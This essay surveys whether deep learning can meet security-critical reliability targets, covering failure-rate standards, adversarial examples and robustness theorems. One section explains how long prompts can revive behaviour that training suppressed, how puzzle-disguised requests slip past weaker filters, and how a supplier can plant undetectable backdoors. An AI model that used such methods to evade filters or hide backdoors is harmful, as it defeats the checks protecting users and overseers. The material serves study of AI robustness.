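# Can deep learning become robust and reliable enough for security-critical use?

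## What robustness, reliability and security demand of a neural network

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers build a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm then tunes those numbers until the function's outputs fit the examples. Deep learning became the main method in computer vision after 2012, when the network AlexNet performed far better than earlier programs on ImageNet, a benchmark for naming the object in a photograph. Chatbots, translation services, medical image analysis and driverless cars now depend on it.

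Neural networks are accurate on average but can still fail in two ways. An attacker can often construct an input that fools a network, and unfamiliar conditions can cause errors without any attack. Both failures matter most in security-critical uses, where people rely on a system that someone else may gain by breaking, such as a face-recognition gate, a malware filter, or an assistant with access to a company's email. Whether research can remove these weaknesses, or engineers will have to design systems that tolerate them, depends partly on what a neural network is and partly on what "reliable enough" means.

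### Training examples in place of a specification

An image classifier is a network that takes a photograph as input and outputs a score for each possible label. The input is a grid of brightness values. For example, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. The network computes the scores through layers of multiplication and addition with simple nonlinear steps. The multipliers are the network's parameters, written θ. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) describes an image network with 66 million parameters.

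Training starts from random parameters and a collection of n examples, each an image xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to every answer, small when the network gives the correct label a high score. The algorithm then looks for parameters that make the average penalty small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For a small batch of examples, the training algorithm calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Language models learn in much the same way, with a stretch of text as the example and the next word as the "label". A further phase of training on specific tasks usually follows.

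The formula covers only the n training examples. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that even a network with zero loss on its training data may make errors on the images it processes after deployment. Theorems bound the loss on new inputs, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

Conventional safety engineering begins with a written requirement, such as "close the valve when the pressure exceeds 8 bar", against which a tester can check the software. Nobody can write down which grids of 150,528 numbers show a pedestrian, so the training examples serve as the requirement, and the National Academies treat the data set as the learned component's specification. It is a poor specification, partly because it leaves open what the network should do with anything the examples omit. Engineers struggle even to establish what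 is missing, because every image lies far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, and because many projects reuse data collected for another purpose. The examples may also fit a rule that nobody intended. If every cow in the data stands on grass, a network that detects grass will appear to detect cows. Engineers can seldom find such a mistake by reading the parameters, because they cannot yet translate millions of numbers into the rules they encode.

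Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give the example of a racing drone whose controller had learned by trial and reward. The drone beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but after a slight change to the track, human champions easily outflew it.

### Failures by chance and failures that someone seeks

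Reliability is the probability that a system behaves correctly over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. A system is robust if it still behaves correctly when inputs are disturbed, unusual or chosen by an attacker. The National Academies define robustness more narrowly, as accurate performance under "a known range of perturbations or disturbances in the input", which leaves out disturbances that nobody foresaw. A system can be reliable without being robust. For example, if nobody tampers with its inputs, a network that labels 99.99 percent of ordinary photographs correctly is fairly reliable, even if it mislabels every photograph that a skilled person has tampered with.

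If a network errs by chance with probability p on each use, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can estimate p by counting errors in a test, then decide whether the harm from errors is acceptable. The estimate holds only while conditions stay as they were during the test, so a definition of reliability has to include those conditions.

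Let A(x) be the set of all versions of an input x that an attacker can produce. The attacker searches A(x) for one version that the network gets wrong, rather than drawing versions at random. If the search is good, the share of versions that the network gets wrong hardly matters. The standard illustration is an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly to people, so that a network gets it wrong. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet labels correctly, and a second version that looks identical to people but that AlexNet labels an ostrich. The large number of pixels makes this possible. Shifting each of 150,528 values by one step on a scale of 255 is invisible, but the shifts add up to as much as switching about 590 of those values from fully dark to fully bright, and the attacker can choose the direction of each shift to increase the network's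 error the most.

Attackers also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 99.3 percent. An input that has worked once will normally work again on every identical copy of the network. An error that would occur by chance once in a billion uses can therefore occur on every use once somebody finds it and has a reason to repeat it.

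Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Under one threat model for a face-recognition gate, a stranger might be able to wear patterned glasses but not touch the camera. Under a harsher one, the stranger might also have a copy of the network to practise on. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, includes safety relative to an attack model among the field's basic definitions. It also criticises much research for assuming narrow and artificial attacks. Studies of image networks often limit the mathematical size of the change to the pixels, whereas an outdoor camera is exposed to rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

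### Three errors in a hundred against one in a billion

According to the National Academies, the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0 percent of ImageNet images correctly, while a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component commonly has to keep its error rate to 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The algorithm's 3 percent error rate is 30 million times that limit, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The committee repeats the comparison in a later chapter with an accuracy of 95 percent and calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

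The 97.0 percent accuracy figure needs correcting. It belongs to EfficientNet-B7, a 66-million-parameter network from 2019, although the committee was describing the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It is also a top-5 score, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. Tan and Le reported 84.3 percent accuracy when the network had only one guess. A machine that has to act on a single answer would have erred on 15.7 percent of the images, about five times the top-5 error rate of 3.0 percent.

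The units are a larger problem. ImageNet errors are errors per image. The committee attaches no unit to its 10⁻⁹, but the figure is familiar from aviation, where it counts catastrophic failures per flight hour. Converting between them takes two further quantities:

catastrophes per hour = images per hour × errors per image × share of errors that end in catastrophe

A camera system that classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, with an error rate of 3 percent makes 1,080 errors an hour. It can stay within 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour only if no more than about one error in a trillion leads to a catastrophe. Most errors are harmless, because the next frame corrects them or they confuse two breeds of dog, but no one can simply assume that the harmful share is that small. If every error were fatal, the network would need an error rate below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, far stricter than one in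 a billion. The factor of 30 million is therefore not a measurement of anything. It is still safe to conclude that a large gap exists for a network acting alone, because no plausible values of the missing quantities would close it.

### The targets that engineers use

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to makers of transport aeroplanes, applies the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, rather than to the whole system. Less severe conditions have looser limits. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so the limit normally applies to a combination of failures. Two channels that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would together meet it, provided that their failures are independent and the aircraft can fly on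 either one. Whole aircraft do not achieve one in a billion per flight. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022, or roughly one in nine million.

The FAA also treats design mistakes differently from part failures. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers may use "development assurance", which means setting requirements, validating them and verifying the design against them, with more rigour where the possible harm is greater. A network's errors are more like design mistakes than part failures, because the same input produces the same error in every aircraft that uses the network. But development assurance starts from written requirements, which a trained network lacks.

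Industrial control has its own scale, the safety integrity levels of the international standard IEC 61508, which run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard in 1997 for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Ladkin (2008) describes how the British safety regulator uses it to judge whether a company has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists limits per demand, from one dangerous failure in 10 demands at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Functions that act more often have limits per hour. Schneider Electric, in *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, explains that engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of all the components in the function and compare the total with the limit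 for the level.

Most of the difference between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in a billion hours comes from the units. At one demand a year, a SIL 4 shutdown function that fails once in 10,000 demands leaves a hazard uncontrolled about once in 88 million hours, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

To get a driverless road vehicle approved in the European Union, the manufacturer has to show that it is free from unreasonable risk to its occupants and other road users within its declared operational domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. The requirement also covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a neural network failing to recognise a cyclist even though the camera and computer are working properly.

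| Field | What engineers count | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, major failure condition | Average probability per flight hour | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Aviation, hazardous failure condition | Average probability per flight hour | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Aviation, catastrophic failure condition | Average probability per flight hour | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure |
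| Industrial control, function needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per demand | Below 10⁻¹ (SIL 1), 10⁻² (SIL 2), 10⁻³ (SIL 3) or 10⁻⁴ (SIL 4) |
| Industrial control, function needed more often | Dangerous failures per hour, summed over the components | A maximum for each SIL |
| Driverless road vehicles in the EU | Risk to occupants and other road users within the declared operational domain | No unreasonable risk, in the judgement of the approval authority |

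A network's prospects depend heavily on which row of the table applies. If error rates meant dangerous failures per demand, a rate of 3 percent would fall within SIL 1, a level that the National Academies suggest for traffic lights at a junction, while 15.7 percent would miss every level. The numerical targets are also all frequencies, which assume that nobody is choosing the moment or the input. An aircraft part that meets the 10⁻⁹ target under ordinary conditions may still be vulnerable to sabotage.

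### How security earns confidence without a failure rate

Security engineers rarely have a meaningful failure rate to quote, so they rely on stated assumptions and a long record of withstanding attack. Cryptography is the model case. The designers of an encryption method publish it in full, say what an attacker may see and do, and name the mathematical problem the attacker would have to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Other researchers then spend years trying to break it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) attributes the field's strength largely to decades of open inquiry, independent review and adversarial scrutiny. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand such scrutiny and to change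 when someone discovers a flaw, because the absence of attacks is weak evidence of security.

Surviving years of attacks is evidence that a cryptographic system is secure, but not proof. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions which AI might overturn. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so experts had missed them for as long as the algorithms were in use. The companies nonetheless maintain in the same statement that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts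 to break them."

It would therefore be unfair to demand of neural networks a certainty that encryption does not have. But because each encryption method rests on an explicit assumption, cryptographers can tell which systems a discovery affects and move them to methods that rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A neural network has no comparable short list of assumptions, so when someone finds an input that breaks it, engineers have to guess how many similar inputs would also break it.

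### Which system has to meet the target

The question whether deep learning can become robust and reliable enough changes with the boundary that one draws around the system.

For the network alone, the question is whether training can produce a function that gives correct answers across its whole operational domain and under every attack in the threat model. The National Academies are pessimistic about this even for chance failures, let alone attacks. They expect that machine-learning components will never be perfect, though they call for research to improve them.

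A wider boundary includes learned safeguards, which are further trained components, such as a second model that screens inputs for signs of an attack, or one that estimates how uncertain the main network is and flags cases beyond its competence. The question is still about deep learning, because the safeguards are also trained and may share the weaknesses of the network they protect. The National Academies note that existing methods have difficulty telling whether the training data cover a new input well, which such a safeguard has to judge.

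At their broadest, the requirements apply to the whole system, including conventional parts such as radar and lidar alongside the camera, hand-written limits on speed or spending, a mechanical stop, and a human operator. The National Academies adopt this reading when they ask engineers to design systems that reach the required failure rate even though their learned components cannot. Designing such systems successfully would make deep learning usable without making any network robust.

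Evidence about one boundary does not necessarily apply to another. An attack that fools an image network in a laboratory may fail against a car that also has radar, and a fleet's good accident record is weak evidence about the networks inside its cars. A whole system can also meet safety targets by doing less. The European Union accepts removing or limiting the automated function as one of the safety provisions for driverless vehicles, and a car that never drives would meet every target in the table. A failure rate is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much useful work the system still does.

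## Mathematical results on what is possible

Several theorems come close to proving that no robust classifier can exist, but each holds only for data, networks and attackers that satisfy its premises, and much of the dispute is about whether real photographs and language models do. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why attackers could fool every known classifier: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

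### Geometry in many dimensions

An image with d brightness values is a point in d-dimensional space. Many places on a globe are far from the equator, but on a sphere of radius 1 in thousands of dimensions, nearly every point lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of the equator. If a classifier labels one hemisphere "cat" and the other "dog", almost every point labeled "cat" is therefore close to one labeled "dog". Dividing the sphere in half differently doesn't help, because of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points within any given distance of it.

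Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to an artificial task: deciding whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 around it. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. They proved that the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

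Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-shaped quantity exceeds with probability μ. The bound holds for any classifier, however it works. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent puts the average point within about 0.10 of an error. Cutting the error rate to one in a billion raises that limit only to about 0.27.

Experiments agreed with the theorem. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, yet a deliberate search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A simpler network, trained on a million points, had an estimated error rate far below one in a billion. That would meet aviation's strictest reliability target, but the network still had adversarial examples that an attacker could use. The theorem does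 not rule out robustness for a network that makes no errors at all, and the simpler network found such a perfect solution when it had an unlimited supply of fresh training points.

The spheres are a poor model of photographs. For MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of the digits and is an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry therefore does not rule out a network about five times as robust as this one, even without better ordinary accuracy.

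Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument to images proper, which they treat as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). They consider a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of the cube. For a random image of that class, either the classifier gets it wrong or a change of length ε gives it a different label, with probability at least

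1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class divided by the density of an even spread over the cube. If the class is uniform random noise, U is 1, and a change of length 1 succeeds for at least 99.97 percent of images. That change is tiny compared with the diagonal of the cube, which is 388 for photographs with 150,528 values.

Unlike in random static, neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other. This crowds the images of a class into a small part of the cube and makes U enormous. For a change of length 10, the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 10²⁷⁵. If regularities halved the range of each brightness value, U would be 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or roughly 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. Nobody knows U for real photographs, and the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of safety. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability ill-posed, but suspect that the true limits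 for complex images are worse than intuition suggests.

They also showed that having more pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. Enlarging every digit in MNIST by copying each pixel into a block of four doubles the length of the change an attacker needs, but it also doubles the length of the image, so the limit does not change. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with about as many values as the enlarged digits, was much easier to attack, which they attributed to the greater variety of its images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the geometric result as "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible", which seems right.

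### How much data robust learning takes

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. They set the noise so that one example is enough to learn a classifier with 1 percent error. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples needed rises to about ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor. For a fixed ε, this number grows with √d, which is about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values.

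This is because one example gives a very noisy estimate of the direction from one cloud to the other. Random noise in a new point mostly cancels out over thousands of coordinates, so the estimate works well on ordinary points. But an attacker can line up every small shift with the errors in the estimate, so that the shifts add up instead of cancelling. The bound applies to every learning algorithm.

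Other kinds of data can avoid this need for more examples. In a second model, every coordinate is either −1 or +1, much as the pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white. Classifiers that only add up weighted coordinates still need many more examples to become robust. But rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 first removes the attacker's small shifts, so one example is again enough. How much extra data photographs need has to be measured, but even needing several hundred times as much would make robustness harder to achieve, not impossible.

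Bubeck and colleagues give another reason to think that a shortage of data is not the only obstacle to robustness. If at least one of N candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to identify a good one grows only with the logarithm of N. But their method tests every candidate against the examples, which may take exponentially long.

### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to find

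The remaining possible obstacle is computation. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples identifies it, but no efficient algorithm that learns from averages over the data can find it. This broad type of algorithm includes the gradient methods that train neural networks. The two classes differ robustly only along a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional space, and averages contain almost no information about which directions those are, so an algorithm would need exponentially many averages to find them. A non-robust classifier for the same task is easy to learn.

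Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, dropped the restriction to one type of algorithm by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption. In their task, the robust classifier tolerates changes as large as the examples themselves, but learning it is still intractable.

Both tasks are artificial and were built to conceal their structure. They prove that robust learning can be hard in principle, but there is no evidence that recognising a pedestrian involves hidden structure of this kind. Computational hardness can also help the defender, as it does in encryption. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes tasks in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with limited computing power has little chance of finding them.

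### Does robustness cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness and accuracy can conflict. In its artificial data, each example has one strong feature that matches the correct label, for example, 95 percent of the time. Each example also has thousands of weak features, which consist of a very small shift towards the correct label plus much larger random noise. A classifier that averages the weak features can exceed 99 percent accuracy. But an attacker who changes every feature by twice the size of that shift can make the weak features favour the wrong label, while the strong feature is too large to reverse. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists this attack, but is only 95 percent accurate.

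For any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ, accuracy under this attack is at most δ·p/(1 − p), or 19δ in the example. A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary inputs is therefore right at most 19 percent of the time under attack. One that uses only the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. The designer has to choose between higher ordinary accuracy and robustness, and more data or computing power does not remove this trade-off.

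Researchers disagree about whether classifying photographs requires a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. When Su and colleagues (2018) compared 18 image networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool, but this may only reflect their training. Yang and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are well separated. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers in the standard test may change each value by at most 0.031. The sets of altered images therefore do not overlap, so some function labels all of them correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from training methods rather than from the data.

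The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. If one drew 50,000 examples from the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, with 3,072 weak clues to match the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, examples with opposite labels would typically differ by more than 3 in at least one value. Shifts of about 0.11 would be enough for the attack. These classes are therefore well separated by the same test, yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples. Gaps between the images in a collection show that a robust labelling of that collection exists, but not that it would carry over to new images.

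### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. A network with a small L cannot reverse its answer after a tiny change in its input.

This outline of the proof ignores constants and logarithms. It starts with n examples of dimension d with random labels of +1 or −1, and a single function f with Lipschitz constant L.

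1. The geometry of high dimensions implies that f is nearly constant over most of the data. The premise, called isoperimetry, is that the probability of f(x) differing from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2cL²), where c depends on the data.
2. To fit the labels, f has to be near +1 on about half of the examples and near −1 on the rest, so it has to be far from its average on many of them. The probability of that is about exp(−nd/L²).
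3. A network with p adjustable parameters, each rounded finely, can represent roughly eᵖ different functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least nd/L², which gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

A network needs about nd parameters to fit n training examples of dimension d while keeping its Lipschitz constant L around 1, whereas fitting the labels alone takes about n. This bound is close to the best possible, because placing a smooth bump around each example gives a robust fit with n(d + 1) parameters.

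MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd, the predicted number of parameters, is about 47 million. In experiments that Bubeck and Sellke cite, accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10 to 90 percent at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. The prediction is therefore too high by a factor of at least 15, presumably because handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the prediction falls to between 0.9 and 9 million, which is about right. The classical rule of one parameter per example gives 60,000.

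Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and for ImageNet the result depends heavily on the estimate of effective dimension. They guess that it is about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, and conclude that a robust network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, which raised the hope that scale alone would make networks robust. But Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40. With 14 million images, that would require only 560 million parameters, and the networks of 2021 already had that many but were not robust.

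The law of robustness gives only a minimum size for a robust network, and reaching that size does not guarantee robustness. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) describes a simple type of model that stays fragile at any size. The law applies only to networks that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise warrants, so stopping training earlier avoids the size requirement.

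Work published in 2026 has mostly clarified the law's premises. The original proof assumed bounded parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks that violate the law without that assumption. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved that two-layer networks of the most common type satisfy it whatever their parameters, up to one logarithmic factor. Peter weakened the premise about the data, allowing extreme values to be more frequent than isoperimetry permits. The original bound then still holds for networks with up to a moderate multiple of n parameters. Beyond that, the bound weakens and requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit, instead of nd. For MNIST at its full 784 dimensions, that is 1.7 million instead of 47 million.

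*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the premise and proves a bound for any bounded data, in which L grows as n to the power 1/d. For MNIST that factor is 1.01, so making the bound this general removes nearly all of its force. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to performance on new inputs under attack, which is what users care about. It derives the same weak growth in general and, for networks with low error, a bound that depends on the size of the attack. It reports no experiments.

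### Removing behaviour from a language model

Developers of language models want to remove behaviours, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, rather than keep an input's label from changing. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one. Each sentence in a prompt is evidence about which component would have produced the text. If each well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by e^β, the odds after k sentences are about α·e^(βk), so the bad component becomes the more likely one once k exceeds about ln(1/α)/β.

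When β is 1, it takes 14 sentences to bring out a component with a weight of one in a million. Training that reduces the weight to one in a trillion only raises the number of sentences to 28. Unless training removes a behaviour completely, a long enough prompt can restore it. The result assumes that the two components differ clearly in every sentence and that nothing outside the model intervenes, though a developer can limit the length of prompts or screen them.

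Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, no filter that uses much less computation than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish the disguised prompt from an ordinary one, so it could block the disguised prompt only by blocking ordinary prompts too. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on a model that solves the puzzle and then complies with the request. It does not cover filters as capable as the model, or rule out a filter that uses much less computation and stops most attacks.

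*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. The supplier can add a hidden check for a digital signature, encoded in slight changes to the input, so that the classifier gives any answer the supplier chooses when the signature is valid. Finding such an input by testing is as hard as forging the signature. For some simple types of network, the paper proves that even a customer who inspects every parameter cannot tell the tampered version from an honestly trained one.

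A theorem shows that a classifier can pass every feasible robustness test even though its supplier can change its answer for any input by altering that input slightly. This does not prevent an organisation from training a robust network itself, but it means that testing alone cannot show that a network from an untrusted source is robust.

### Falsehoods without an attacker

Language models also state falsehoods when nobody is attacking them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of strangers. They considered calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. They proved that such a model makes false claims of this kind at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

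The argument uses the Good-Turing estimate: the share of a sample made up of facts that appear only once estimates the probability that the next fact drawn will be new. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. Because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the many plausible false ones, most of the unseen statements it generates are false.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument by linking how often a model makes false statements to how often it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first phase of training.

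A model can avoid inventing answers by saying "I don't know". For example, a program that looks questions up in a fixed database and otherwise declines to answer never invents one. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of false answers partly on tests that score a wrong answer no lower than an abstention, which makes guessing the best strategy. They propose giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence threshold for answering. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 90 percent likely to be correct.

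### Human vision as an existence proof

A common reply to impossibility theorems is that people recognise objects robustly, so a robust classifier must be possible. Bubeck and colleagues use this argument against the idea that no robust classifier exists, though they grant that people make some errors.

The argument is partly circular, because researchers usually define an adversarial example as a change that people do not notice and take the human label as correct, which makes people robust by definition. Still, the labels people give to photographs define a function whose output seldom changes when the pixels change slightly. So for changes of that size, neither the geometry of photographs nor a conflict between robustness and accuracy rules out robust recognition of everyday objects.

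People might not withstand the attacks that networks face. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate how every pixel affects the output and try again thousands of times, which nobody can do to a brain. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) first states that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, then makes the safer claim that "the perturbations that fool neural networks do not fool humans". Perturbations designed for a particular person might still fool that person.

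Human vision also provides little evidence about what training can achieve with reasonable resources, since evolution did part of the work. It does suggest that recognising objects does not amount to solving a cryptographic puzzle. The comparison with humans is less encouraging for language models, because people fall for fraud and manipulation, which an assistant that reads a company's email has to resist.

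### Perfection and useful failure rates

Several of these theorems show that perfect security is impossible under conditions close to real use. If training leaves any trace of a behaviour, a long enough prompt can bring it back. A filter that uses little compute cannot protect every model from every prompt, and no amount of testing can rule out a backdoor planted by a supplier.

None of these results rules out a failure rate low enough to be useful for deep learning in general. The geometric bounds would rule it out if photographs resembled static, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy would rule it out if recognition depended on clues smaller than the attacker's changes. Human vision is evidence against both conditions for everyday objects. Only the bound on false statements gives a numerical failure rate in a realistic setting. For a calibrated model that has to answer every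 question about obscure facts, the lowest achievable failure rate could be 20 percent, which is too high for any safety-critical use.

Abstaining removes that floor. It also offers a way around the geometric bounds, since a classifier that may decline to answer need not assign every point in the cube to a class. The drawback is lost service. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can still push images into the "don't know" region. If a gate stays shut when in doubt, such an attack causes a delay rather than a break-in, but an aircraft in flight may have no safe way to decline.

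Most of the theorems about attacks also prove only that a harmful input exists, not how many attempts an attacker would need to find it. An attacker who needs 10 attempts is a much greater threat than one who needs 10³⁰. For the networks that people build, only experiments can determine the number of attempts needed.

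## Attack and defence experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

Most experiments with attacks use small photographs, on which researchers have been attacking and defending classifiers for more than a decade.

### The discovery and the first lasting defence

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a given image. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, including AlexNet and a network with about a billion parameters. Random changes did much less harm. In two small networks that read handwritten digits, random noise with a typical size of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors. The changes the search found averaged about 0.06, yet they fooled both networks on every training image.

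Some of the altered images also fooled networks that were not used to create them. Among the digit classifiers, the share ranged from 2 to 87 percent, depending on the pair of networks. An attacker without a copy of the target network may therefore be able to create such images using a substitute. Communications of the ACM reports that Battista Biggio and coworkers demonstrated a similar attack at about the same time. Attacks can also work on physical objects. The magazine describes a toy turtle, printed by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, that Google's image-recognition service mistook for a rifle from various directions.

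*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to the way networks add up many small shifts in the input. This explanation led to a fast, one-step method of making such examples. Mixing them into the training data, which is called adversarial training, even reduced a digit-recognition network's errors on ordinary images. But *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained on one-step examples, with a large limit on the size of the change, had no resistance to attacks that took several steps.

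Mądry and colleagues instead stated the goal as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss on an image x with label y, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner part finds the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer part finds the parameters that keep the average of those worst losses small. If an image's loss under the worst change is small enough, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it.

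No one can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking repeated small steps. They ran this search from 100,000 random points around the same image, and it always ended at a similar loss. They took this as evidence that the search came close to the true maximum, though they acknowledged that rare points with much higher loss could exist.

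Mądry and colleagues tested CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With ordinary training, their network reached 95.2 percent accuracy on unaltered images. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8 percent under the strongest attack they tried. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label. Accuracy under attack was higher on handwritten digits, at 89.3 percent, and they concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach". They published their networks and invited others to break them.

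### Defences that failed when others tested them

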